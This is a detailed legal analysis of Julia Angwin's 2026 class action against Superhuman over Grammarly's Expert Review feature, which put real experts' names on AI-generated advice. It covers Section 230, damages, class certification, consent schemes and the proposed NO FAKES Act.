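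Angwin may not be able to use Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre USA* (2023), a model said she had licensed her image to a skincare company for limited use and then found it on the websites of Amazon and other retailers. A judge in Koeltl's court held that sections 50 and 51 protect privacy, not intellectual property, and that Section 230 therefore shielded the retailers. Koeltl does not have to follow that decision, but it fits the statute's origins, since Abigail Roberson had objected to the exposure rather than the loss of a modeling fee.

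If he does follow it, Superhuman still has to show that someone else provided the text of Expert Review. The retailers in *Ratermann* had displayed a supplier's pictures. Under Section 230, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, and a company has no immunity for information it helped to create.

*FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), decided by the appeals court above Koeltl's, shows that a small role in developing content may be enough for a company to lose immunity. LeadClick managed a network of marketers, some of whom sold diet products through fake news sites. It did not write the sites, but it knew about them, and its staff sometimes told the marketers what to change. The court therefore held that LeadClick had helped to develop the content and denied it immunity.

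Superhuman designed the feature that produced the comments, and nobody outside the company had written them before a customer pressed the button.

The company could still try to argue that the other provider is the experts themselves, and that Grammarly merely passed on ideas from their published work, much as a search engine displays a passage from a website. That argument would work for an accurate quotation but not for Laura, since Angwin never wrote about her.

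The company that supplied the language model is a better candidate. Mehrotra has said the names came from popular models, and the Authors Guild says Grammarly's AI features use GPT, OpenAI's family of models. Superhuman could therefore argue that OpenAI provided the information and Grammarly only displayed it. But a language model produces text in response to instructions, and Superhuman wrote the instructions that called for real people. Both companies may have helped create the comments, in which case Superhuman would have no immunity even if most of the words came from OpenAI's model.

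The Section 230 argument would also be hard to reconcile with the transformative-use defense, because Superhuman would have to deny any part in creating the comments while claiming, under *Comedy III*, that it added something creative to the experts' identities. A defendant may plead inconsistent defenses, but Koeltl would be unlikely to accept both.

When Angwin sued, courts had decided little about whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. During the 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. His remark was not binding, and the Court did not settle the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him by inventing an accusation of embezzlement. The judge applied ordinary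 defamation law, taking into account OpenAI's warnings to users, and did not rely on Section 230.

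## Injury, damages and the proposed class

If Superhuman broke the law by using the experts' names, the experts would still have to show how that harmed them. How much they could recover depends on the kind of injury they prove and on which state's law applies. To recover as a group, they would also have to persuade Koeltl that their claims belong in one case.

### What the experts say they lost

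Angwin alleges in her complaint, *Julia Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), that she lost control over the commercial use of her name, that Superhuman paid her nothing for it, and that users might blame her for bad advice.

Angwin's loss of control over her name is the easiest injury to prove. It happened when Grammarly first showed her name to a user without her permission, so she needs evidence of the display and her own testimony about how it affected her. New York courts can award damages for distress even if the plaintiff lost no income. But there is no scale for putting a dollar amount on the distress of an investigative reporter who finds her name on someone else's editing advice, so two juries could reach very different figures.

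To recover the unpaid license fee, she would have to show what a company would have paid to use her name. In *Grant v. Esquire* (1973), a case from Koeltl's court, a magazine had put Cary Grant's head on a clothing model's body. The judge said that Grant could recover the market value of the use as well as compensation for hurt feelings, and noted an active market in celebrities' names and faces.

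The actors in the Lovo case could point to what buyers had paid for their recordings, but writers have no comparable market for lending their names to editing software. Angwin might call a literary agent as a witness. She could also cite the 70/30 revenue split that Mehrotra described to The Verge for people who build AI agents for Superhuman's store, with the larger share presumably going to the builder. Superhuman would reply that the builders earn their share partly by doing work.

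The Authors Guild sees a wider loss, arguing that companies are taking income writers could earn by licensing AI products based on their work. Its example is Amazon's "Ask this Book," which lets readers converse with a book. An expert seeking damages for this kind of lost opportunity would need evidence of a particular deal that fell through or paid less because of Expert Review, and Angwin does not allege one.

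The harm to Angwin's reputation is the most vivid injury and perhaps the hardest to prove. She suggests that a user who followed the advice and got a bad grade or a poor performance evaluation might blame her. She also wrote that inventing a patient for a news story "could end my career as a journalist." Both are predictions, and better evidence would be a lost assignment, a user who thought less of her, or a survey showing that customers believed the experts had written the comments. Most people who have read the passage about Laura probably saw it in Angwin's own articles or the coverage of her suit, where they learned that she had not written it.

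Mehrotra called the experts' criticism "valid" in his LinkedIn apology, which Bernoff reprints in *The inadequacy of Grammarly's apology*. Angwin could quote the apology to show that the advice was unlike hers, but it does not show that anyone's reputation suffered.

### Yearbook photographs and the need for proof

A federal court can hear a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. Judges have disagreed about how it applies when a company uses people's names and pictures to sell subscriptions. Several of the cases involve Ancestry.com, a genealogy company whose databases include old school yearbooks.

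In March 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled that a former high school teacher had standing to sue Ancestry. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026), the teacher represents a proposed class of people with no connection to the company whose names and likenesses it allegedly used to promote paid subscriptions. The judge also found the misappropriation claims plausible. However, Mealey's *Copyright Act Preempts Certain Arguments In Ancestry Photo-Use Suit* (2026) reported that she held that federal copyright law displaced some of the plaintiffs' theories.

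The ruling does not bind Koeltl, but it should help Angwin. If a company injures a teacher by using her yearbook picture to sell subscriptions, it presumably also injures a journalist by selling editing advice under her name.

Another judge in the same California court had reached the opposite result five years earlier. In *Meredith Callahan v. Ancestry.com Inc* (2021), the plaintiffs said that Ancestry's use of their yearbook records had upset them and amounted to theft of their intellectual property, and that they had spent time investigating it. The judge held that none of this gave them standing. Angwin has a stronger case because Grammarly put her name on advice she had never given, whereas Ancestry was showing genuine records.

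A plaintiff who wins this argument at the start of a case can still lose later. Inside Class Actions' *Ohio Federal Court Grants Summary Judgment on Right of Publicity* (2024) describes a man named Wilson's suit against Ancestry over his yearbook photographs. The judge refused to dismiss the suit but ruled for Ancestry after seeing the evidence. Ancestry had used his image in the marketing he complained about only when his own lawyer searched for it. A suit against Accucom, which runs a people-search website, failed for the same reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accucom Wins Dismissal of Publicity Suit Over Lawyer Site Check* (2025). In Illinois, two more plaintiffs lost to Ancestry because they had too little evidence that it had used their information for a commercial purpose, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ancestry.com Defeats Suit Over Improper Use of Consumer Images* (2025).

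Angwin is better placed than Wilson was, because Newton received advice under her name while researching his own column, before she had hired a lawyer. But he was on a free trial, so his test does not show that a paying customer ever saw her name. In February 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a publicity claim over a commercial database with a free trial. In *Free-Trial Commercial Database Defeats Publicity Rights Claim*, the law professor Eric Goldman complained that courts were producing "increasingly haphazard legal standards" in such cases. Superhuman's logs could show whether subscribers saw Angwin's name, and how often.

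The logs matter even more for obscure experts. Kishonna Gray's name appeared when she and Jill Walker Rettberg tried the feature together. If nobody else saw it there, Superhuman could argue that her position is like Wilson's.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), where a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court allowed 1,853 of them to recover for the false flags because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. The rest could not recover because the errors had stayed in the bureau's files. The experts in *Angwin* have an advantage, since Expert Review seems to have produced names only when somebody was using it. Almost every name must have had at least one viewer, though some experts may have had only one.

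### What each state's law provides

| Remedy | California section 3344 | New York section 51 |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual damages** | Yes | Yes |
| **Fixed minimum** | $750 per person | None |
| **The company's profits** | Those attributable to the use | Not mentioned |
| **Punitive award** | Available | Available for knowing use, if the jury chooses |
| **Legal fees** | The loser pays the winner's | Each side normally pays its own |
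| **Injunction** | Available | Available |

Under section 3344, an injured person can recover $750 or her actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the unauthorized use that were not already counted in those damages. Angwin quotes only the opening of the section and never mentions the $750, but she asks for "statutory damages," which none of the other laws she relies on provides.

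The $750 minimum does not increase each time a company uses a person's name. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company had put an authenticator's name on 14,060 certificates for collectibles without his consent. He sought $750 for each certificate, or more than $10 million, but a California appeals court held that he was entitled to $750 in total.

Angwin will probably not receive even that, because as a New Yorker she is likely to lose her California claims. She would then also lose her clearest basis for claiming Superhuman's profits. New York's section 51 compensates people for "injuries sustained" and does not mention what the defendant earned. Her unjust enrichment claim, which seeks all the revenue from the alleged wrong, will probably fail too. Section 50-f, New York's law on the use of dead people's identities, is more generous and gives the estates it covers at least $2,000,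 plus profits.

New York does let a jury award Angwin exemplary damages if Superhuman knowingly used her name unlawfully. Her best evidence of knowledge probably comes from the week of March 4. By then, reporters had told the company whose names were appearing, and it responded by inviting experts to opt out while it kept the feature running. Proving knowledge before that week would be as hard as it is under section 3344.

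Angwin quotes the passage on exemplary damages but leaves them out of the list of remedies at the end of her complaint. The omission is unlikely to matter, because a federal court can grant a winning plaintiff remedies she did not ask for.

Under California law, whichever side wins a section 3344 claim can recover its legal fees, so a plaintiff who loses may have to pay the company's lawyers. Angwin may avoid this if Koeltl decides only that California law does not apply to her, since Superhuman would then be claiming fees under a law that does not govern the dispute. A Californian who sued separately and lost would face a greater risk of having to pay.

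### Where the $5 million comes from

Angwin does not ask for any particular total in damages. Her complaint mentions $5 million in the part that explains why a federal court can hear the case. Some accounts misread this as a demand for at least $5 million, including thehuman2ai's *Grammarly's CEO defends Expert Review* (2026), which gives the figure as the "minimum damages sought."

Federal courts can hear a class action based on state law if the members' combined claims exceed $5 million, there are at least 100 members, and at least one of them is a citizen of a different state from the defendant. Angwin asserts that the combined claims exceed $5 million but does not show how.

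California's fixed minimum of $750 per person would not bring the total above $5 million unless the class had at least 6,667 members, and Angwin alleges only that there are "at least hundreds." A class of 500 would reach $375,000 at that rate. To pass $5 million, its average claim would have to be worth more than $10,000, with the difference coming from actual damages, profits or punitive awards.

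Courts usually accept a plaintiff's good-faith estimate unless she clearly could not recover that much. As a fallback, Angwin has also pleaded that her own claim exceeds $75,000, which is enough for an ordinary federal suit between citizens of different states. The Supreme Court has allowed class members with smaller claims to join a case when one plaintiff's claim is large enough.

### How much of a subscription a name is worth

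Profits could make the California claims worth much more than the fixed minimum. Section 3344 makes profits easier to prove because a plaintiff has to show only the gross revenue attributable to the use, and the company then has to prove any expenses it wants to deduct. However, it is difficult to decide which revenue is attributable to the use.

A customer who pays $12 a month spends $144 a year on Grammarly. Expert Review was one of about a dozen AI tools in the paid version, so dividing the price equally among them would assign it about $12 a year. That division makes little sense if, as Mehrotra says, hardly anyone used the feature, because most subscribers were presumably paying for something else. Even those who liked Expert Review may have valued the advice more than the names, and a court would have to separate the two. It would then have to divide the value of the names among the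 experts, and Stephen King's name was surely worth more to Grammarly than a game scholar's.

Superhuman's overall revenue suggests a possible range. At $700 million a year, the company would have taken in roughly $393 million between the launch of Expert Review and its withdrawal. If the experts' names accounted for 0.1 percent of that, their share before expenses would be about $393,000, or $786 each for 500 people. If the names accounted for 1 percent, the share would be $3.9 million, or nearly $7,900 each. Both percentages are invented, and no published evidence supports either. But they show how much the total would depend on the percentage chosen, which economists for the two sides could dispute for months.

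Even the $393 million is a doubtful starting point, because some of it probably came from contracts that had little to do with Expert Review. Times Higher Education reports that Grammarly lists Stanford University, Boston University and the University of Pennsylvania among its clients. A university that buys accounts for its students is unlikely to have renewed them because one tool mentioned John Carreyrou.

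Superhuman's internal records would be a better guide than arithmetic. The company may have tested whether people who saw the names were more likely to subscribe, or forecast what the feature would earn. Its lawyers could point to renewals after March 11. If subscribers did not leave when the names disappeared, the names were probably not the reason they had stayed. A rise in cancellations would be harder to interpret, since some customers may have left in disgust at how the company had treated the experts.

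In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), users sued over advertisements that showed their names and pictures to their friends. To show economic injury, they quoted Facebook's own executives on how valuable a friend's recommendation was, and a federal judge in California agreed that they had plausibly alleged such an injury. The case, which included a claim under section 3344, later settled for $20 million. People who filed claims received about $15 each, far less than the $750 minimum in that section.

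### What an injunction would add

Angwin also wants a court order stopping Superhuman from using the experts' names unlawfully. Superhuman's withdrawal of Expert Review does not automatically defeat this request. A defendant who voluntarily stops normally has to show that the conduct is not reasonably likely to start again. Otherwise, a defendant could stop when sued and resume once the case was over.

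Superhuman has said it is working on another version that will offer "significantly more benefit to both users and experts." Mehrotra describes a system that experts would choose to join, which makes it less likely that the company will use their names without consent again. But he could change his mind, and an injunction would make his promise legally binding. If the company then used an expert's name without written consent, a judge could punish it for contempt, and the expert would not have to prove the whole case again.

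Angwin requests an injunction requiring Superhuman "to comply with California and New York law," but the order would have to be more specific. Federal rules require an injunction to describe what the defendant may not do, and Superhuman already has to obey the law. A useful order might forbid the company from displaying a living person's name beside AI-generated advice without written permission, in Grammarly or any successor product.

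An injunction alone would do little for most of the experts. In March 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles approved a settlement of claims that a company had used people's personal information in free trials to market its subscriptions. According to Mealey's *Final Approval Granted For Injunctive Settlement In PII Free Trial Case* (2026), the company agreed to stop using Illinois class members' information that way. The two class representatives received $2,500 each, and legal fees and costs were $492,500. A similar settlement with Superhuman would give ordinary class members even less, because Superhuman has already stopped the disputed practice.

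### Whether the experts can sue as a class

Angwin proposes a class of everyone in the United States whose name Superhuman used for Expert Review without consent. It covers the use of names in the business and education versions of Grammarly and in Superhuman Go, the company's platform for AI agents, until the date of judgment. A subclass covers people who "resided in New York State." Experts living abroad fall outside both, even if Americans saw their names.

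The class definitions need some changes. New York's choice-of-law rule depends on a person's domicile, which can differ from residence, and Angwin does not specify when members of the subclass must have lived in the state. She also does not expressly exclude the dead, although none of her claims is available to them. Koeltl could fix this by limiting the class to people who were alive when Grammarly used their names.

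One requirement for a class action under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is that the class be too large for everyone to join the suit individually. Courts in New York generally presume that 40 people are enough, so a class of hundreds, as Angwin estimates, would easily qualify. The New York subclass must meet the same requirement, and should do so without difficulty given how many writers and journalists live there.

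Angwin's lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told Nieman Lab on Thursday morning, the day after he filed the suit, that he had since heard from "40 to 50 people" who objected to being featured, according to a passage reposted by Miguel Afonso Caetano. The figure is weaker evidence of the size of the class than it may appear, because he was counting people who had contacted him, not new plaintiffs or confirmed class members. More people may also have contacted him later.

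The members' claims must also raise common questions, and Angwin has a strong argument that they do. The experts all complain about the same feature, and Superhuman asked none of them for permission. One common question is whether displaying a name beside generated advice counts as a purpose of trade, and the answer should be the same for a novelist as for a historian.

Angwin's claim must be typical of the other class members' claims. It is typical in the ways that matter for liability, although probably few of the experts had advice as bad as the passage about Laura attributed to them. She and her lawyers must also represent the other members adequately, which means having no serious conflict with them. She says there is none, but one could arise over how to divide any money, because equal payments would favor little-known scholars, while payments based on the commercial value of a name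 would favor someone like King.

The hardest requirement to meet is predominance, which means that the questions the class members share must outweigh those a court would have to answer separately for each person. If the domicile rule applies, Koeltl would have to find out where every expert lives and apply the law of perhaps dozens of states. Some states have no publicity statute, and the others differ on what a plaintiff must prove and what she can recover. He is therefore unlikely to certify the national class as Angwin has defined it.

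The New York subclass avoids most of this difficulty because one statute would govern everyone in it. Its members' damages may differ, but the Second Circuit, which reviews Koeltl's decisions, has held that such differences do not by themselves prevent certification. Koeltl could decide for the whole subclass whether Superhuman broke the law and leave damages for later. Angwin would still need a method of calculating damages that fits her theory. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a class because its economic model included losses that the surviving theory did not cover. A model that attributed all of Grammarly's subscription revenue to the experts' names would have a similar flaw.

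A court must also find that a class action is better than the alternatives. Angwin argues that each person's damages may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. This is plausible, since few lawyers would sue a company of this size to recover $750.

### Finding the members

When records are poor in most consumer class actions, people can easily show they belong to the class by swearing that they bought the product. The experts cannot do this, because they had no way of knowing what Expert Review showed its users. Unless someone sent them a screenshot, they need Superhuman's records, which Mehrotra says the company has not tagged by name.

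The notes to *Grand Theft Grammarly*, a podcast episode with Angwin and Romer-Friedman, invite people to email the law firm if they want it to look for them in "the list of experts that Grammarly used." But Angwin said that no public list existed. The lawyers may have been using names collected from press reports and screenshots. If the models chose new names for each draft, as Mehrotra's account suggests, a complete list would exist only after someone had extracted the names from the logs.

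Poor records need not prevent certification. In *In re Petrobras Securities* (2017), the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Koeltl's court, required only that a class have an objective definition, not that a plaintiff show in advance an easy way to find every member. Whether Grammarly displayed someone's name is an objective fact, even if establishing it is tedious. Some experts will share a name with other people, but the short biographies should usually show which person the name refers to.

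Angwin wrote that everyone affected would automatically become part of the class once the judge certified it, which is correct for the kind of class she proposes. The court would then arrange for individual notices to everyone the lawyers could identify with reasonable effort. Members could opt out by a deadline and keep the right to sue on their own, which might appeal to a novelist who has a valuable name and already has a lawyer. The result would bind everyone who stayed in, including those who never heard about the case or would have preferred to fight it differently.

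New York allows one year to bring a claim under section 51, so claims over the first uses of Expert Review would ordinarily have begun to expire in August 2026. But a proposed class action generally suspends the deadline for the individual claims of the people it covers, at least until a judge refuses to certify the class. Someone outside Angwin's proposed class, such as a British journalist whose name Grammarly showed to users in New York, cannot count on that suspension.

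## Consent, payment and a proposed federal right

Superhuman first responded to the complaints on March 9 by letting experts have their names removed by email. Two weeks later, on *Decoder*, Mehrotra invited them to build their own AI editors and sell them through the company's platform. New York's statute requires the company to get written permission before it uses a name. The three arrangements differ mainly in who has to act first, which under email removal was the expert.

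### The email opt-out

To use the opt-out, an expert had to know that Expert Review was showing her name, and few people could find out. There was no public list, and Angwin learned that her name was being used only because Newton came across it by chance. Trying the feature was not a reliable way to check either, as Kaitlyn Tiffany's failed attempts showed. If she had not read The Verge's article, she could reasonably have concluded that Expert Review was not using her name.

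The opt-out does nothing for people who don't know Grammarly is using their names. Suppose a student pastes in an essay about cholera, and a comment recommending a livelier opening appears under the name of a historian of medicine who does not use Grammarly. Only the student sees the comment and has no reason to tell the historian, who has the same grievance as Angwin but doesn't know to opt out. Jon W, a commenter on Language Log, made the same objection, calling the opt-out "a little challenging" because nobody could check whether Grammarly was using their name.

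She could have written to the company as a precaution. But if the models chose new names for each draft, as Mehrotra's account suggests, Superhuman had no entry to delete. It would have had to keep a list of objectors and screen every suggestion against it, which might also have removed other people with the same names. Carl Sagan and bell hooks had died, so they could not write in to object.

Mehrotra told The Verge that the first few experts to complain had asked to opt out and that the company "addressed what they asked for." That may be a fair account of how it treated them, but the company took the other experts' silence as consent, even though most of them had probably never heard of the feature.

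### Permission in advance

If Superhuman had asked for consent first, it would have needed a fixed list of people who had agreed, instead of using whoever the models produced. That list would have been much shorter and would probably have left out specialists such as Kishonna Gray, whose appearance beside an essay on her own subject was one of the feature's more impressive results.

It would also have left out critics of the technology industry. Newton wrote that each name he saw seemed "less likely to have ever agreed to this" than the last. Users would have received advice under the names of willing experts, who might not have been the most relevant, but that drawback follows from letting people refuse.

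Media companies, including The Verge, already accept this kind of inconvenience when they ask guests to sign a release. An expert lending her name to generated advice would need a more detailed agreement than a podcast guest because, unlike the guest, she wouldn't know what was being said under her name. She would want to know what kinds of drafts her name could appear on, whether she could see and reject suggestions, and how quickly the company would remove her if she changed her mind.

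### Agents that experts build themselves

Mehrotra's proposal goes further, because the expert would supply the advice as well as the permission. He described a text box in which the expert writes instructions, along with "triggers" that set when the software applies them. For example, an editor might write what she does when a story opens with too much background. She would then review the results, see which suggestions users had ignored, and correct the ones she thought were bad. He compared this to training a new employee.

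This would address the flaw Mehrotra had conceded in Expert Review, that software cannot infer how people edit from their published work. Patel doubted that writing the method down would be enough. He said his producers, who spend part of every week trying to write like him, still found it hard after years of his corrections. Mehrotra replied that an agent's quality would depend on the work its creator put into it, and that most newsletters and YouTube videos are bad too.

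When Patel asked for an agent that already worked well, Mehrotra named Grammarly. Patel objected that grammar has rules. Mehrotra then mentioned a tool from the company Gamma that turns text into slides, and agents that businesses had built to remind their salespeople which questions to ask. He said several experts had built agents too, but he didn't name any. His examples show that the platform can apply a company's checklist, which falls far short of reproducing an editor's judgment.

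The payment terms are also vague. Mehrotra said that the company's store had "a 70 / 30 revenue split" similar to those of other products, but he didn't say who gets which share. App stores have traditionally given developers 70 percent, so the expert would probably get the larger share. Mehrotra suggested that an expert might find 1,000 people willing to pay $100 a year, which would earn her $70,000, or $30,000 if the company kept the larger share. But Grammarly's whole paid version costs $144 a year, and he was assuming that customers would pay over two-thirds as much again for one person's advice.

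Patel asked why Superhuman had used his name for free if it had a system for paying people. Mehrotra answered that the system did not exist when Expert Review launched and that the two features were very different. That answer explains the timing but does not settle what the company owes for the months when Expert Review was running. The revenue split pays experts for agents they build, so Gray would be paid only if she built one, and only for that new work.

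Superhuman could ask experts who join the platform to give up any claims over its past conduct. Such a release would bind only the people who signed it. While a class action is pending, a judge can also restrict misleading offers to potential class members.

Patel's broader complaint was that he was being asked to invent a new business because AI companies had already taken his existing work without paying, which he called "a pretty hard sell." Mehrotra replied that he was not there to defend what other companies did with people's work, and that creators could take the opportunity or leave it. The plan seems fair enough as an offer that creators are free to refuse, but it does not compensate them for the past use Patel complained about.

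### The comparison with YouTube

Mehrotra's model for this is YouTube, which Viacom had sued over clips that users uploaded. He said YouTube gave creators extra help despite winning the case. That help included Content ID, which finds copies of a copyright owner's material among the uploads and lets the owner take them down or collect the money they earn. YouTube also shared revenue with people who made their own videos.

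The victory was less complete than he suggested. After YouTube's first win, the Second Circuit revived part of Viacom's case in 2012. YouTube then won a second ruling, and the companies settled in 2014. YouTube also relied on a federal copyright law that protects websites from liability for users' uploads if the sites remove infringing material when they learn of it. Superhuman's opt-out resembled that procedure, but New York's publicity statute has no such exemption, and Superhuman's own software produced the comments, whereas YouTube's users had uploaded the videos.

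Patel argued that YouTube could never have offered to have Marques Brownlee, a popular technology reviewer, edit people's videos without paying him. Mehrotra answered that YouTube helps creators find copies of their work and get paid afterwards, but doesn't prevent the copying.

By that standard, Superhuman would have given experts a way to search for their own names and paid them for each appearance. It offered no such search and had not tagged its logs by name. YouTube has been moving toward extending this kind of help from people's videos to their identities. After The Verge published its article about Expert Review, YouTube invited Patel to preview a system for detecting AI-generated likenesses.

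### Angwin's case for a federal right

Angwin wants Congress to give everyone in the country a right to control the commercial use of their identity. In a passage of her *New York Times* essay quoted by FlowingData (2026), she describes a "global crisis of consent" and argues that state publicity laws are too uneven to deal with it, because some cover only advertising and some protect only celebrities.

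She also thinks two bills before Congress are too narrow. The NO FAKES Act would restrict AI-generated replicas of people but, in her view, would not cover the use of names in a text service like Grammarly. The Student Athlete Fairness and Enforcement Act would protect names, but only those of student athletes.

The Authors Guild, which has a similar position, supports the NO FAKES Act and has urged Congress to add express protection for authors' names, so that a writer's remedies do not depend on where she lives. It also wants AI companies to license the books they train on. Authors could then use the licenses to forbid output that recognizably includes their work or names. This would let them give or refuse consent before companies like Superhuman built anything on the models.

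In *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes* (2026), Jennifer Rothman, a University of Pennsylvania law professor who specializes in the right of publicity, finds Angwin's call for new legislation "somewhat mystifying" because Angwin's case looks strong under existing law. Rothman writes that almost every state protects people's identities through statutes, judge-made law or both, and the few that have not addressed the question have not rejected the right. She thinks Angwin could add claims, including one under the Lanham Act for falsely implying that Angwin endorsed the product.

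*Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law*, published the same day by Authors Alliance (2026), reaches the same conclusion. The organization, which also represents writers, calls the existing state laws "more than adequate to the task" and warns that a broad new law could do damage that is hard to undo.

Both are probably right about Angwin, whose state has a statute that fits her complaint well. The argument for a federal right is stronger for the other experts, because one federal rule would remove the differences in state law that make a national class unlikely.

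The Lanham Act is already federal, so a false endorsement claim under it could have the same advantage. But the experts would have to show that customers were likely to be misled about their involvement, and Superhuman would point to its disclaimers. Federal law has no equivalent of New York's rule that a company must get permission before using a person's name to sell something.

Rothman describes Angwin as advocating the NO FAKES Act to help with lawsuits like hers. The passage FlowingData quotes suggests otherwise, since Angwin criticizes the bill there for not covering what Grammarly did. Rothman likewise writes that the bill might not apply to Angwin's claim.

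### What the NO FAKES Act would cover

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual a right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The version that the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate in June defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or appearance. It must be part of a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission.

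The bill would not have covered Expert Review's use of Angwin's name on typed comments, because a name is neither a voice nor a visual likeness. Adding her photograph would probably not have changed that, because an existing photograph is not a new, computer-generated representation. The bill would have applied if Grammarly had read the advice aloud in a convincing copy of her voice.

Recent state laws about AI have also often focused on replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which updated the state's publicity statute in 2024, added liability for distributing software made mainly to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. The new software provision did not mention names, which remained protected under the statute's rule about advertising. New York's December 2025 amendment on dead performers also concerned replicas.

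Congress could not fix the omission just by adding "name" to the definition. The bill's realism requirement limits it to convincing fakes, which excludes a crude cartoon of a senator. Realism can't limit a law on names in the same way, because a name looks the same in a forged endorsement as in a book review. Such a law would need some other limit, such as New York's requirement that the use be for advertising or trade.

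If the bill had covered names, some of its other rules would have helped the experts. A company could not use a disclaimer, or its disclosure that it had used AI, as a defense. A license to replicate a living person could last no more than ten years and would have to be in writing, signed, and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A company that is not an online service would owe at least $25,000 per work containing an unauthorized replica, compared with California's $750 per person.

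But under the bill, such a company would be liable only if it knew that the person had not authorized the replica, or deliberately avoided finding out. It would escape liability if it removed the material as soon as feasible after learning of the violation. If the same rule applied to names, it could have excused much of what Superhuman did, since the company could say that it did not know which experts the models would select and that it withdrew the feature within days of the first reports. The experts would again have had to find their own names and complain, so New York's requirement of consent in advance protects them better.

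The bill will not affect Angwin's case, because it would apply only to conduct after its enactment. It would override some state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, though not those that existed on January 2, 2025. That provision would not cover a claim about a name alone.

### Criticism, parody and citation

Angwin's critics worry that a broader right might silence biographers, who have to name their subjects, often against the subjects' wishes, and parodists, who may have to imitate someone closely for the joke to work. Authors Alliance notes that two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, have also objected to the NO FAKES Act. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns when the committee considered the bill, and Senator Alex Padilla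 commented on its obligations for digital platforms.

The drafters have tried to answer these objections by exempting replicas in genuine news reports, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and ones whose use is "fleeting or negligible." A documentary or biographical work may include some fiction, as long as it does not give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

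An exception is less useful if a platform removes the work before a court has considered it. Under the bill, platforms can protect themselves by taking material down when they receive a valid complaint. The revised version lets the person who posted the material object, which Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* presents as better protection for free speech. But the objector has to sign in person before a notary, while the complainant can sign electronically. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, but does not have to. That wait is usually too long for a satirist responding to the week's news. The bill penalizes people who knowingly file false complaints by at least $25,000 each time.

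These exceptions were written for replicas, and a law about names would need a separate exception for ordinary citation. J.W. Brewer, in a comment on Language Log, imagined a business that edits documents to follow the rules in Strunk and White's *The Elements of Style*. He thought the business should be able to say so without paying the authors' heirs, provided it was careful about how it referred to them. Like Expert Review, it would use writers' names to sell editing, but Strunk and White published the rules it would apply, and customers would know that the authors weren't involved. An exception for accurate references to published work would cover Brewer's business but not the invented patient in Angwin's supposed advice.

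Rothman has a different objection, that the bill could weaken people's control over their identities. In April she argued that the previous version let others authorize replicas without ensuring that the person depicted had given knowing and specific consent. The bill introduced in May would have let an authorized representative sign a license for a living adult, but the June text requires the person's own signature, which meets part of her objection. Rothman also pointed out that the bill does nothing to stop an authorized replica from deceiving the public. An expert could license a copy of her voice to give advice she had never seen, and listeners who mistook the advice for her own would have no remedy under the bill.

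Rothman also doubts that copyright is a good way to protect identity. Angwin wrote that she would "be happy to copyright myself," because copyright seemed to be the only law anyone regularly enforced online. Rothman replies that this would help only if people kept control of the copyright. Journalists might not, because newspapers that already own their articles might ask for rights in their identities too. The NO FAKES Act would avoid the worst of this by forbidding living people to transfer full ownership of the right it creates, although they could still license it.

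The bill has come closer to passing than its predecessors. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* traces it from a 2023 discussion draft through versions introduced in 2024 and 2025. Senators introduced the current version on May 20, 2026, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18.

On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether it might apply to the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, or to satire from sites like The Onion. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's other lead sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is." The Senate could still take up the bill by an ordinary vote,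 but if both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
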